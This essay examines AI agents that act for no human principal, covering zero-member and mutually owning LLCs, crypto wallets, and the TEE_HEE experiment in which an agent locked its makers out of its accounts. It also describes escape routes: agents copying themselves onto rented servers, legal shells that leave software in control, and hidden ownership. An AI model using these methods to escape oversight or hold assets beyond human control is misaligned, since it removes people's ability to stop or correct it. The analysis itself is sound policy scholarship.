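# AI agents with no human owner, and whether law can tie them to one

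## What it means for an AI agent to have no human principal

An ownerless AI agent is one that in practice acts for no human principal, even if someone owns its code on paper. A principal is the person or organisation for whom an agent acts and whose instructions it should follow. A client is a lawyer's principal, and a traveller who tells an AI system to book a flight is that system's principal. Nearly all AI agents in use today have a principal. Possible exceptions include a trading program that keeps running after its owner's death and software that controls a company with no human members. Such cases matter to whether people will keep any say over the economy once AI systems do most of the work, because one common reason for optimism depends on each of those systems acting for somebody.

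An AI agent is a program, built around an AI model, that pursues a goal through many steps without a person directing each one. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), the legal scholar Frank Fagan uses the example of planning a birthday party to show how an agent differs from a chatbot. A chatbot asked for help returns a list of things to consider, while an agent works out a theme and a guest list and shops for the gifts.

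### The argument that people stay included

"Gradual disempowerment" and "the intelligence curse" are names for the worry that most people could lose their income and political influence because nobody needs their labour any more, even if no AI system rebels. *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (Greenblatt, 2025) proposes giving every person a capable AI representative, aligned with that person, before this has gone far. The representative would invest its principal's savings as well as anyone else's agent could. It would also warn its principal when a company was slipping out of its shareholders' control, or a democracy out of its voters'. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks this would resolve most of the problem, though the post is a set of quick guesses that took about an hour and a half to write.

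The part about investing rests on an older idea, which Paul Christiano set out in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any plan an AI with its own goals could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous plan that would gain them about as much. ("Stealing" here means copying.) Suppose people own 95 per cent of all capital when their labour loses its value. If their agents invest as skilfully as everyone else's, and people save at the same rate as other owners, they should still own roughly 95 per cent later on, and can live off it.

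Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, gives the fullest picture of such a world in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He imagines that everyone has a personal advocate closely tied to its principal. The advocate of a family with an asthmatic child sets a price for diesel trucks to use their street, and a delivery company's agent either pays it or picks another route. Ten thousand residents' agents instantly form a bargaining coalition against a polluting factory. The British research agency ARIA has a programme with a similar vision, in which AI agents are "our faithful representatives" (Obadia, 2026).

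Critics have mostly attacked the assumption that everyone's representative would be good enough. Commenters under Greenblatt's post asked what a cheap model could do for its user against a government running tens of thousands of copies of a better one, and what any representative could win for a worker who has nothing left to bargain with. The Toronto computer scientist David Duvenaud accepts that agents aligned to one person would work on the problem for that person, but argues that even fully aligned representatives won't necessarily solve the collective action problems that matter most. These objections are serious, but they don't address a different weakness in Greenblatt's remedy, which is that giving every person an agent doesn't ensure that every agent has a human principal.

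Fagan gives the example of an automated newsletter. Software collects articles from the web, arranges them into an email, sends it to subscribers and takes their payments. Suppose one woman owns it, and it makes $1,000 a month after server costs. While she is alive, she can spend that money or have her AI representative invest it for her. If she dies and nobody else knows the newsletter exists, subscribers go on paying because, as Fagan points out, losing the record of ownership doesn't stop the software. The $1,000 a month then accumulates unused, or the software spends it on advertising and more servers, so the income would serve no living person even if everyone had a perfect AI representative.

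A thousand dollars a month is too little to threaten anyone. Christiano's assumption also implies that an ownerless agent that invests only as well as everyone else's agents, and saves no more, keeps a constant share of total wealth, so if it starts small it stays small. The size of the gap therefore depends on how much wealth such agents begin with, how much more people hand over to them, and whether they have some advantage in growth. In the discussion below the post, Christiano worried about people giving their resources to an unaligned AI "that seemed like a good idea at the time".

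Competition might not close this gap by itself. Krier expects it to weed out agents that serve their users badly, since users can switch very easily. That may well hold for agents that people hire to represent them, but the newsletter's subscribers are customers. They can cancel if it gets dull, but they have no say over what happens to the money. Krier pictures an agent's loyalties as a set of nested dolls, with the law outermost, the service provider's terms inside it and the individual user at the core. An ownerless agent could fully obey the law and the provider's terms and still have no user at the core.

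### Companies, wallets and keys

Software cannot ordinarily own anything in law. Two devices let it hold property in effect.

A limited liability company, or LLC, is a legal person, which means it can own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Its owners, called members, normally risk only what they invested. They set its internal rules in an operating agreement and can usually replace whoever manages the business. A legal shell is a company or trust through which an AI agent holds property and makes contracts.

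The other device is the crypto wallet. Cryptocurrency is money with no bank in charge; a network of computers records who owns it on a shared ledger. Moving it requires a private key, a long secret number used to sign payments. A wallet is a program or device that stores these keys. The network checks that the signature is valid, but not who or what produced it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) stresses that possessing the key gives control of the funds without any verified human identity, and that nobody can disable a wallet at the level of the network's own rules. An agent with the only copy of a key can therefore spend money that no human can access, even if a court would say that the money belongs to someone.

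### Title, control, benefit and liability

Lawyers and economists have long treated ownership as a bundle of elements that can be separated. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) borrows an example from Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom, in which a person may use a piece of land but not sell it. Four elements of the bundle matter for AI agents.

Legal title is a right to the agent's code and assets that a court would recognise. Practical control is the ability to instruct the agent, change it or switch it off, which in practice means having the passwords, keys and access to the server. Receipt of the benefits means getting the money the agent earns or the services it performs. Liability is the duty to answer for harm, which does little for victims if they cannot find the person who bears it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses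 the term "thin" identification for connecting each AI action to a human principal, and compares it to the checks banks use to identify their customers. Such identification is difficult because agents can copy themselves, merge and vanish.

An agent can lack any of the four and still have the rest. In the table, the launcher is whoever starts the agent, as distinct from the developer that trained its underlying model.

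| Missing element | Example | Where the others lie |
|---|---|---|
| Legal title | A user formally disowns an agent but still gives it orders and enjoys its work | The user has control and benefits, and a court might well impose liability |
| Practical control | A launcher can no longer instruct or stop an agent, which still sends its surplus earnings home | The launcher has title, benefits and liability |
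| Receipt of the benefits | An owner lets an agent spend everything it earns on its own running, but can switch it off | The owner has title, control and liability |
| Liability that anyone can enforce | An anonymous owner takes profits through accounts that no court can trace | The hidden owner has title, control and benefits |

For the inclusion argument, control and benefit count most. A user who formally disowns an agent but keeps using it remains its principal in every way that affects power. The dead woman's newsletter is the reverse case. Her heirs probably own it without knowing, but nobody controls it or receives the money. The cases in between are less clear. An agent that nobody controls but that pays the person who launched it still gives a human some spending power. An agent whose owner takes nothing from it but can shut it down remains under a human veto for as long as the owner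 is around to use it.

### Why autonomous agents usually have owners

An autonomous agent can still have an owner, though much of the writing on this subject treats "autonomous" and "ownerless" as the same thing. Autonomy means that the agent works without supervision, which doesn't settle who profits from its decisions or who gets sued over them. As Arbel and colleagues observe, agents already make countless decisions that no human reviews, and people delegate so that they don't have to make those decisions themselves. They can still be the agent's principals, just as an investor who never looks at what a fund manager buys is still the manager's client.

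An early essay on the danger shows how easily the idea of a company that no human runs can turn into the idea of one that no human owns. *Ascended Economy?*, which the blogger Scott Alexander published on Slate Star Codex in 2016, starts with an investment fund run entirely by software. Investors send it money and, with luck, get more back a couple of years later. No human runs the fund, but every investor is a human beneficiary. A few lines later, the essay describes "robot companies with robot workers owned by robot capitalists". Automation explains the robot companies and workers, but the robot capitalists need a separate explanation, since at some point humans must have stopped receiving the profits.

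Present-day agents are far from having no human principal. According to Qu and colleagues, users launch them, set their goals and pay for their computing, so an agent stops when its user kills the process or revokes its credentials. The "self-sovereign agent" they describe could earn enough to cover its own costs and move between servers, but even that agent could exist to make money for its creators. They describe three ways to handle the money when such an agent copies itself. Each copy might have an independent wallet and keep all it earns, which leaves the launcher with neither control nor income. All copies might instead share one wallet set up by the launcher, who could then restrain them by withdrawing the funds. Or each copy might have a private wallet for its running costs and pass on part of any surplus above a set threshold. Qu and colleagues expect the two arrangements that pay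 the launcher to appear before the independent one. They base this forecast on incentives and there is no data to support it yet, but it seems sound because people rarely give away something that makes money.

Fagan makes the same observation about today's market, where owners typically identify themselves and take the profits, but thinks this may change because owners want to avoid tax. If nobody can tell who owns a program that prepares simple tax returns, its income is hard to tax, and it can undercut a rival whose owner pays. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Fagan cites, describes programming an AI to do your bidding, renouncing ownership and enjoying its services tax-free. Both scenarios would trouble a tax office, but neither need involve an ownerless agent, because a secret owner is still an owner, and a person whose bidding the agent does is still its principal. Outsiders may be unable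 to tell a hidden owner from a missing one, so any count of ownerless agents will be unreliable.

### Four routes to ownerlessness

Fagan lists three ways in which AI can lose its link to an owner: accident, deliberate design and emergent behaviour. Company law adds another.

An agent can lose its principal accidentally, through neglect. The owner dies, the firm that ran the agent dissolves, or somebody forgets that a program is still running on a rented server. Most neglected software soon stops because the payment card expires and the hosting company cuts it off, but an agent with its own income can keep running. Leibo and colleagues describe one that finds its own funding, pays its own server costs and outlives its owner by years before it does some harm, and nobody can then find a person responsible for it. Such an agent usually still has a legal owner, since the law usually assigns abandoned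 or inherited property to someone by default, but nobody is left who knows or cares about it. Neglect is therefore the easiest of the routes to reverse, because the agent has a principal again once an heir finds the password.

Renunciation by design means launching an agent and deliberately, permanently giving up the power to direct it. Some launchers may do this because of tax, fear of lawsuits, or curiosity. Qu and colleagues mention release as an open-ended experiment and compare it to the early days of Bitcoin. Announcing that the agent is free is not enough if the launcher keeps a copy of the key. The launcher has to destroy that copy or seal the agent inside secure hardware that even its makers cannot open.

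In an escape, the owner loses control of the agent without having agreed to it. An agent that can rent servers and copy itself onto them might keep running after its owner has shut down the original. The owner would then have title to the agent, and perhaps liability for it, but no way to stop it. Owners therefore have good reason to guard against escapes, and equally good reason to deny afterwards that the agent was theirs. In a less dramatic version, agents create other agents unprompted. Cowen suggests that nobody owns these new agents, because no owner ordered them. Fagan would apply accession, the old property doctrine by which a calf belongs to the owner of the cow, for as long as anyone can trace the parent agent.

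The remaining way for an agent to have no human principal is to be placed in a company with no people in it. The person who launches the agent puts its money and contracts into the company, gives the software control of the company's decisions, and leaves. The company legally owns the assets, and a victim can sue it, but no human receives its profits or can change its course. This arrangement is possible if an LLC can go on existing after its last member has gone. Companies routinely open bank accounts and sign leases, which an escaped or forgotten agent has trouble doing, and the bank or landlord may never learn that this one has no people in it.

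## How a company with no members could put software in control

In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, explains how to put software in control of a company under existing American law. His method, which he first published in 2014, creates a zero-member LLC, a company that continues to exist with no members and runs as its operating agreement prescribes. No legislature has to grant rights to software, because the rights belong to the company, which the program controls.

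### The four steps

1. The founder, who will usually also be the agent's launcher, registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a named program decides, within any limits the founder cares to write in.
3. The founder transfers to the company any equipment that belongs to the system, along with any intellectual property in it.
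4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

The first and third steps are routine. The second depends on what *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, Burri and colleagues, 2017) calls the algorithm-agreement equivalence principle. A contract can make its terms depend on any outside fact that a court can check, so an operating agreement can adopt a program's output as the company's decision. Businesses already do this on a small scale when a computer accepts an online order. The legal scholar Lauren Scholz has suggested that a contract may be too vague to enforce if it defers to an algorithm in an open-ended way. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer contracts, and that the founder can make the agreement as exact as necessary.

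The program can be simple. Bayern's examples include a broker that resells cloud computing and an escrow agent, which holds a buyer's money until the seller delivers. The company does need a way to respond to lawsuits, since a court can rule against a defendant who never answers. The founder could keep a lawyer on retainer whose only power is to defend the company. Nobody inside the company has the right to overrule the program, though regulators can still act against the company, creditors can sue it, and the state can seek to dissolve it.

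Some founders might have respectable reasons for wanting this. Bayern and his European co-authors imagine someone who endows a permanent digital archive and trusts software more than future trustees to stick to the mission. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA when he wrote *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), thinks people would also launch such companies to finance terrorism, to escape liability for what their software does, or out of the same curiosity that leads people to release computer viruses.

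### The time limit on having no members

The last member's withdrawal is the disputed step. Each American state has its own LLC statute, and many states base theirs on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model text that has legal force only where a legislature adopts it. Under the model, a company that loses its last member has 90 days to find another before it dissolves. Under Minnesota's version, a company dissolves upon "the passage of 90 consecutive days during which the company has no members".

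The founder can switch this rule off if it is a default, meaning a rule that applies only if the parties have not agreed on something else. The uniform act lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change, and the 90-day rule is not on the list. The official comment to the 2013 revision describes every ground for dissolution in that section as a default, except dissolution by a court or by the state administration. Based on the text, Bayern seems to be right that an operating agreement can replace 90 days with a much longer period. Fagan, who has more doubts about the device as a whole, agrees that dissolution after 90 days is not mandatory.

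A New York LLC dissolves when it has no members, but the statute allows a gap of 180 days or, as Bayern and colleagues quote it, any "other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". The clause sets no maximum. However, it exists to give the last member's legal representative, such as an executor, time to take over the business. If a founder set the period at 500 years so that the company never needed a successor, a judge who disliked the result could cite the clause's purpose against it. Virginia may be easier. By Bayern's account, its statute lets people create an LLC with no members and sets no default deadline for replacing a last member who leaves.

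Even if a court held that the company had dissolved, the company could still sue and sell property during a winding-up period, which can last years. Bayern suggests that a program could remain in charge during this period too. That may be right, but winding up means paying the company's debts and distributing what is left, so it would hardly suit an agent that is trying to accumulate wealth.

### Scherer's objections

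Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, made the fullest attack on the device in a series of blog posts in 2017 and a 2019 article in the *Nevada Law Journal*. Part of his argument rests on the wording of statutes. New York defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", and Scherer infers that a company stops being an LLC once its last member leaves. He argues that statutes based on the uniform act require either members or managers to run the company. He also takes New York's use of "him or her" for a manager as a sign that legislators had humans in mind.

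Bayern answers each point from the statutes. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the same law provides for an LLC that temporarily has no members. Under the uniform act, a "member-managed" company is one that is not manager-managed, so the label doesn't guarantee that the company has any members. As for the pronouns, companies have managed other companies in New York for decades. Several states let people register an LLC with no members and hold it until they need it.

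These replies show that an LLC without members is not a contradiction in terms. They are less convincing for a company that is never meant to have members again. A shelf company is expected to get an owner, and so is a company whose only member has just died. Bayern admits that shelf companies differ from a company run by software, but he is right that most of Scherer's textual argument would rule out both.

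Scherer also argues that judges would reject the device as absurd, even if the wording of the law allows it. Bayern asks how the question would reach a judge. Suppose that a robot's company buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot lives there and sue. Dissolving the company would help nobody in particular. The seller has already been paid and has no obvious claim to the house, and it is hard to say what legal wrong the neighbours have suffered. Courts have also accepted odd companies before. Bayern and colleagues cite *Salomon v Salomon* (1897), in which the English courts recognised a company that was really one man's business, although most people had thought the legislation did not allow it.

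The house is a convenient example because the robot has harmed no one. The first real case could easily involve a company that has cheated its customers. The judge would then have good reason to decide that the company had dissolved or that the founder had never really left. LoPucki expects such companies to be common because he thinks software-run companies would have their greatest advantage in crime, since they have no one who could be imprisoned.

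Other scholars take the device seriously but do not fully accept it. LoPucki calls Bayern's reading of both the New York statute and the uniform act "questionable". Fagan wrote in 2026 that companies without human managers are "likely prohibited", although he also calls the LLC the surest way to create one.

### Two companies that own each other

Bayern has another version that avoids the argument about missing members. The founder registers two LLCs, each with an operating agreement that hands its decisions to the program. Each company admits the other as a member, and the founder then withdraws from both, leaving each company as the other's only member. The 90-day clock never starts, and Scherer's definitions are no obstacle, because LLC statutes generally count a company as a person who can be a member.

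Corporate law has long restricted arrangements like this because directors could use them to make themselves hard to remove. In Delaware, for example, a subsidiary generally cannot vote the shares it holds in its own parent. LLC statutes typically have no such rule. Even if they did, neither company would need to vote, because the operating agreements already put the program in charge.

LoPucki thinks this version probably works under the LLC statutes of all or nearly all American states. His agreement is persuasive because he opposes such companies and thinks people should not even experiment with them.

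The pair may also give the program more freedom than a zero-member LLC would. By default, an LLC's only member can rewrite its operating agreement at any time. A's only member is B, and the program makes B's decisions, so the program could rewrite the rules meant to bind it unless the founder has forbidden this. A zero-member LLC has no member with that power, so the program can change the founder's agreement only if the agreement allows it.

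A company can also have human members and still leave software in control. Bayern describes an LLC with 1,000 members chosen largely at random, each of whom accepted a small payment to join. Any new business decision needs the agreement of 990 members, and the founder has paid 20 of them to always vote no. The members cannot direct the program or share in its earnings, so they are not its principals in any useful sense. A simpler arrangement has four sympathisers who can interfere only if all four agree, which leaves some human control because they may all change their minds. If the founder stays on as the only member, the founder is still in control and can rewrite the agreement and take the money.

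Bayern had assumed that a corporation could not serve the same purpose, because its directors must be human. LoPucki tested this by registering BA 230 Corporation in Delaware. Its founding document stated that it would have no board of directors and that an LLC would manage it instead. Delaware granted the charter, accepted an annual tax report that named no director, and still listed the company in good standing in August 2017. This is good evidence that a registry will accept a corporation with no human director. It is weaker evidence that the structure is valid, because registry staff do not decide that, and LoPucki himself was behind the company throughout.

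### Filings, signatures and bank accounts

A more practical objection is that somebody has to sign a company's paperwork. A Delaware corporation needs a registered office in the state, a registered agent who receives legal documents there, and a named human the agent can contact. An officer or director must sign its annual report under penalty of perjury.

People have to do some of this, but they can be hired. Commercial firms act as registered agents for thousands of companies each. LoPucki found nothing in Delaware law that required the agent, the contact or the person who files the founding papers to know who ultimately owned the company. Nominee directors can be hired too, and they follow their client's instructions and resign on request. The busiest have held more than 4,000 directorships each. Bayern adds that the operating agreement is a private document. Under the uniform act, the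 founder files only a short certificate with basic details such as the company's name, address and registered agent, so nothing in the filing would show that a program makes the decisions.

Requiring signatures therefore does little to put a human in control, though it makes the program depend on people it has to keep paying. If the registered agent quits and nobody replaces it, the state can eventually dissolve the company. A nominee who works out that the client is a program could also refuse an instruction or go to the police.

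Banks are probably a bigger obstacle than registries. LoPucki describes an experiment in which the political scientist J. C. Sharman emailed 54 company-formation firms in 22 countries, asking for a company and a bank account without offering certified proof of identity. Seventeen firms were willing to form the company, but only five would supply a bank account without notarised identification, and only two would supply an anonymous account. An agent with a crypto wallet can do without a bank for some purposes, but many landlords and suppliers want ordinary money.

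### Why one state's ban might not be enough

Most governments sell company charters, and some depend heavily on the income. Delaware got more than a quarter of its revenue from this business in 2004. LoPucki argues that governments compete for these fees by asking little of the companies they register, and that this would make software-run companies very hard to stop.

The argument depends on how states and countries treat each other's companies. A founder can register a company in one place and run the business in another. Nearly everywhere, the second place lets the company operate and leaves its internal organisation to the law of the first. If Virginia allowed zero-member LLCs and New York did not, a Virginia LLC with no members could still rent an office in Manhattan. New York could tax it, sue it and seize its property there, but only Virginia could dissolve it.

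A company can also change its legal home by merging into a new company elsewhere, selling that company all its assets or, in many places, filing papers to convert. LoPucki checked eight foreign jurisdictions, and all except China and Japan allowed companies to move both in and out by at least one method. A program could also register copies of its company in several places in advance. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions, each with a 90 per cent chance of banning such companies. If a program had a company in each, one would survive on average. If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that at least one survives is about 65 per cent.

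This makes a ban by a single state look weak, but LoPucki also describes a stronger remedy that states have rarely tried. An American state may refuse to let an outside company do business there, so long as the state does not interfere with interstate commerce, and any government can seize assets within its reach. States have mostly required only registration and a fee because they had little reason to ask for more, but software with no owner might give them a reason.

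In earlier work, Bayern argued that a company with no members adds little, because with the help of one willing person a program can already do almost anything a company can. LoPucki replies that the willing person is a safeguard, since even a criminal has some limits, can go to prison, and cannot make a hundred copies of himself. His reply seems right for the inclusion argument, because a program that controls an empty company has no collaborator who can take the money or stop the program.

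### English, German and Swiss versions

Outside the United States, a founder would find it harder to remove every human. An English company must have at least one human director. A limited liability partnership, which resembles an LLC, would make this easier because it needs no directors and its two required members can both be companies. If both members left at the same moment, English law would not automatically close the partnership. But a creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and with no members to approve the accounts, the registrar would eventually strike it off the register. Bayern and colleagues expect a partnership with members to last longer.

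German lawyers have argued about the "no-man company", a company with no members, for over a century. A German limited company can lose its only owner by accident, for example if it inherits its own shares. In 1915 the jurist Max Hachenburg argued that it could then go on indefinitely. The prevailing view today is that it survives only for a transitional period before dissolution. One of the main objections has been that such a company has nobody to make its decisions. Bayern and colleagues point out that this objection is much weaker if software can make them. The directors must still be human.

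Swiss law forbids a company to own all of itself, whether directly or through a subsidiary. A Swiss foundation has no members, but it must have human trustees and a purpose that benefits someone, and a public authority supervises it permanently. Of the eight foreign jurisdictions in LoPucki's survey, the Cayman Islands came closest to American law. An LLC there must have a member, but two LLCs can own each other, and neither needs a human manager or has to report its owners' names.

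*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), a European proposal, deliberately keeps humans involved. It describes a limited company whose daily operations are directed by an AI system. The company is the legal person, and the proposal compares it to existing firms in which computers make operational decisions while human-controlled entities are formally liable.

### State laws on blockchain-run companies

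Three American states have passed laws for decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. A DAO is a group that pools money and makes decisions through programs on a blockchain, the kind of shared ledger that records cryptocurrency. Its members usually vote using tokens. In 2021 Wyoming let LLCs register as DAOs, and Tennessee followed in 2022. Utah's 2023 law gives DAOs a legal form of their own.

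These laws help with the second of Bayern's four steps. Wyoming expressly allows a DAO to be "algorithmically managed", and Tennessee allows management by smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically. A founder in either state has less need to argue that an operating agreement can defer to software.

These statutes are much less useful to a founder who wants to leave. Legislators wrote them for groups of people who vote, and allowing software to manage a company does not settle whether the company can exist with no members. As first enacted, Wyoming's statute also included two safeguards: people had to be able to update the programs that managed the organisation, and the organisation would dissolve if it approved no proposals and took no action for a year. The second safeguard would end an abandoned shell company, but not one whose software agent keeps trading.

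### Which version would hold up

No one in this debate has cited a court decision about a software-run company without members. In 2017, Bayern and colleagues knew of no litigation over the English versions, and nine years later Fagan was still discussing what the law would probably allow. The nearest thing to a documented test is LoPucki's corporation, which had a law professor behind it and no AI in charge. The lack of known examples is only weak evidence that there are none, because such a company would look like any other in the public register.

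The pair of LLCs that own each other is the American version most likely to survive a challenge. A judge could reject the zero-member LLC on several reasonable grounds, because it relies on a rule about temporary gaps in membership to support a permanent one. Rejecting the pair would be harder, because each company has a lawful member. A legislature could fix this more easily than a court, by requiring every LLC to have a human somewhere up its chain of owners, but companies could then move elsewhere, as LoPucki points out.

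Even a valid pair would not produce an ownerless agent if the founder could still log in to the server. LoPucki counts a program as controlling a company only if its human creator can no longer modify the program.

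## TEE_HEE, an agent locked away from its makers by secure hardware

The founder of a software-run company can promise never to log in to its server again, but nobody can check the promise, because people cannot choose to forget a password. In October 2024 a small team tried to get around this with an AI agent called TEE_HEE, which they ran inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator should not be able to read or change. The agent had an account on X, formerly Twitter, and a cryptocurrency wallet. Its makers set up both so that they themselves could not use them for the first week.

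### How a processor can keep secrets from its operator

Whoever runs an ordinary computer can read everything in its memory, including passwords and keys. With a TEE, the processor encrypts the memory used by a chosen program and blocks all other software from it, even the operating system. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that phones use TEEs for fingerprint checks. Cloud companies also rent TEEs to customers who want to keep their data private from those companies. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier describes the idea as a separation of roles, in which Microsoft might run the machine and Intel might secure the processor, while the customer controls the data.

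A program inside a TEE can also generate its own secrets, such as a random password or private key, within the protected memory. If nothing in its code sends the secret out, no human ever sees it, so nobody has to forget it.

Outsiders still need evidence that this has happened. Remote attestation provides it through a signed statement from the hardware showing which program a machine is running. The processor computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Anyone with a copy of the published program can compute its hash and compare the two.

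The comparison shows which program is running, but someone still has to read the program to find out what it does. The attestation would be valid even if the code sent every spare dollar to the launcher. Some people who put agents in TEEs intend to remain their principals. *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes a user who gives a trading agent some money and a private key and wants to protect both from whoever runs the server. So a TEE can lock out the host, the launcher or both, depending on the code inside it.

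### How TEE_HEE took over its accounts

TEE_HEE's makers came from Nous Research, an AI company, and Flashbots, which develops software for the Ethereum blockchain. They worried about what they called the "mechanical turk problem", after the chess machine with a man hidden inside. The makers of popular AI accounts such as Truth Terminal still held the passwords, so followers could not tell whether a post came from the AI or from a person.

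The Ethereum wallet was easy to keep out of the makers' control because the program generated the private key inside the TEE and never sent it out. The X account was harder because X lets people recover an account by phone or email, so the makers had to close off both routes.

The makers first gave the program the address and password of an existing email account. The program checked that the account had no recovery options and replaced the password with one it had generated. Next it logged in to X through a browser and changed the password there too. It linked the X account to the email account it now controlled, removed any phone number and connected apps, and ended all other sessions, so that a maker still logged in on a laptop would lose access. Finally it obtained a digital permit from X to read and write posts, so it no longer had to use the browser every time. From then on it posted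 every half-hour.

The TEE produced its attestation immediately after the password change, and the signed statement included the account's username. The published code could include that username only after taking over the account, so the statement was evidence of the takeover as well as of the code.

TEE_HEE ran on dstack, a framework from the company Phala. Phala's *We Know the Truth of AI Agent* (2024) explained how an outsider could check the attestation. The outsider had to confirm that the processor was genuine, that the machine had started from the published system software, that this software had no back door, and that it had then loaded only the published program.

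Parts of this chain were incomplete. Rebuilding the system software from its source code was not yet guaranteed to produce an identical file, so a checker had to inspect the finished file instead. Phala could not publish the configuration file because it also contained secrets, such as access keys for other services. Phala offered a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the file named the right program without revealing the rest. Outsiders had to take the file's other contents on trust.

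The setup also did not stop people from making money from the agent. Thirty-four minutes after the makers announced TEE_HEE, someone created a cryptocurrency token called TEE, which reached a nominal value of $45 million within about a day. Phala wrote that the attestation made it easy to verify that the agent had no link to the token. The attestation could show that the agent's code did not issue the token, but not who had bought it. The makers said they had no connection with any token, but the public had only their word for it.

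### What the makers gave up and what they kept

The makers gave up the passwords to TEE_HEE's email and X accounts, so they could no longer post as TEE_HEE or delete its posts. They also could not alter the program while it ran, because the machine had no administrator login. They never had the private key to TEE_HEE's wallet.

The makers could still switch off the machine and had a way to regain the accounts. Seven days after launch, the program would print the account credentials to a log that they could read. Phala dates the launch to 29 October 2024, so people were due to regain the X account on 5 November, and could then keep it or hand it to a new AI. Nous Research mentions no such release for the Ethereum key. If the program never revealed that key and no encrypted copy survived, nobody could have accessed any money in the wallet after the machine was switched off.

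Before they locked themselves out, the makers had also written the agent's program and chosen its model, which determined much of what it would do.

TEE_HEE was close to ownerless for a week by the tests of control and benefit, because nobody could give it new instructions or spend its money. But its makers could stop it at any time and knew they would get the account back. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a launcher can give up the keys, but much weaker evidence that anyone would want to do so permanently.

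### Who could still interfere

Nous Research acknowledged that the makers could "pull the power plug" on the single machine that ran the agent. A TEE prevents the host from reading or altering a program, but the host can always stop running it. Running copies on many hosts would make the agent harder to shut down, though each host would want payment.

X could suspend the account at any time. X and the email provider could presumably also reset the password, so the agent had exclusive control only as long as neither company intervened. Nous Research suggested that platforms could run their login systems inside TEEs, which would make such accounts easier to hand over, but a platform seems to have little reason to give up power over an account with no owner. No company had similar control over the agent's Ethereum wallet, so X could not take the agent's money even if it suspended the account.

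TEE_HEE was a one-week experiment, so it avoided the question of updates. A program that has to run for years will need repairs, so someone must be able to update it, but whoever can do that can also change its goals or make it hand over its money. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) quotes a builder who described three ways to decide who may update an agent in a TEE: a single key, a group of keyholders who must agree, or the voting rules of a DAO. The holder of a single key would effectively own the agent, while DAO voters would be something like its shareholders.

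The AI model that composed TEE_HEE's posts ran outside the TEE. The program sent its requests to OpenRouter, a commercial service that gives access to many companies' models, and Nous Research said it was trusting OpenRouter to run them faithfully. OpenRouter could have refused the requests, substituted another model or rewritten the replies, and the attestation would have looked the same. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of ways to identify AI agents, treats proving which code an agent runs and proving which model produced an output as separate problems. The makers probably had another way to shut the agent off, since somebody had to hold the OpenRouter account.

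An agent could remove this hold by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, inside its own TEE. Some of Nvidia's AI chips now have a protected mode for this. But the agent would need far more computing power than a program that only sends requests to someone else's model.

Everyone who relied on the attestation also had to trust Intel, which made the processor, because only Intel's signature distinguishes a real attestation from a file anybody could write. In *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual suggests that a government could compel a chip maker to help it get past the protections, but calls this speculative.

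### After researchers broke the hardware

In October 2025, a year after the experiment, researchers announced that they had extracted secret keys from fully updated machines that used Intel TDX (The Hacker News, 2025), the technology that protected TEE_HEE. According to Schneier, the attack defeated the latest protections from all three big chip makers in this market.

The attacker needs physical access to the machine. Intel and AMD do not consider their products responsible for preventing such attacks, but Schneier points out that TEEs are supposed to guard against exactly the people who have physical access. Phala had told readers in 2024 that even hackers with physical access could not tamper with the agent. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on reducing the damage, explains that a fix requires changes to the hardware, though machines in closely guarded data centres are harder to attack.

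For an agent locked in secure hardware, this undermines both parts of the claim to exclusive control. A host might have a copy of the agent's private key and could then spend its money. It might also forge an attestation to present an agent as free while a person gives it orders. Nothing suggests that anyone did this to TEE_HEE, but an attestation alone is no longer good evidence that an agent has no owner. Outsiders also need to know where the machine is and who has physical access to it, and the Ritual engineer points out that standard attestation covers neither.

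Flashbots trusts the cloud providers that host its products not to attack them. Its *T-time attack analysis* (2025), which concerned a separate weakness, concluded that the products were safe for that reason. Flashbots said that the physical attacks had not compromised any of its production systems, and that it was designing a way to prove that a machine sits in an approved data centre. Relying on data centre operators is sensible engineering, but it puts an identifiable company in charge of the building, and a court can order that company to switch the machine off.

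A launcher could split the key instead. In one scheme from *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, several machines run copies of the agent and each holds a share of the private key. They can sign a payment only if enough of them agree, so one dishonest host cannot take the money. But somebody has to pay for several copies of the agent, and the hosts might collude.

The break helps the inclusion argument in one way, since hardware that was supposed to lock people out for good may not keep out a determined authority that can get to the machine. But it also hurts the argument, because a hidden owner, already hard to tell from a missing one, could now use a forged attestation as evidence that no one controls the agent.

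### Why builders want agents they cannot control

Hu, Liu and Rong studied why people want to give up control of a valuable agent. They held 13 interviews, each lasting 60 to 90 minutes, with people, mostly programmers, founders and researchers, who had deployed "decentralised" agents. They also analysed ten recordings of public talks, eight of them from a 2025 Ethereum summit.

The main reason was trust. People who deposit money with a trading agent worry that its creator will steal it, and people who buy a token worry that the creator will suddenly sell a large holding. One interviewee said people trust these agents because the keys are "held by agents, not humans". Another argued that the only way to end the fear of back doors was to run the agent in a TEE and prove each of its decisions. Some disliked leaving so much power with any one company. Others simply wanted an agent that would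 carry out an organisation's policy at 3 a.m. without anyone getting up to sign a payment.

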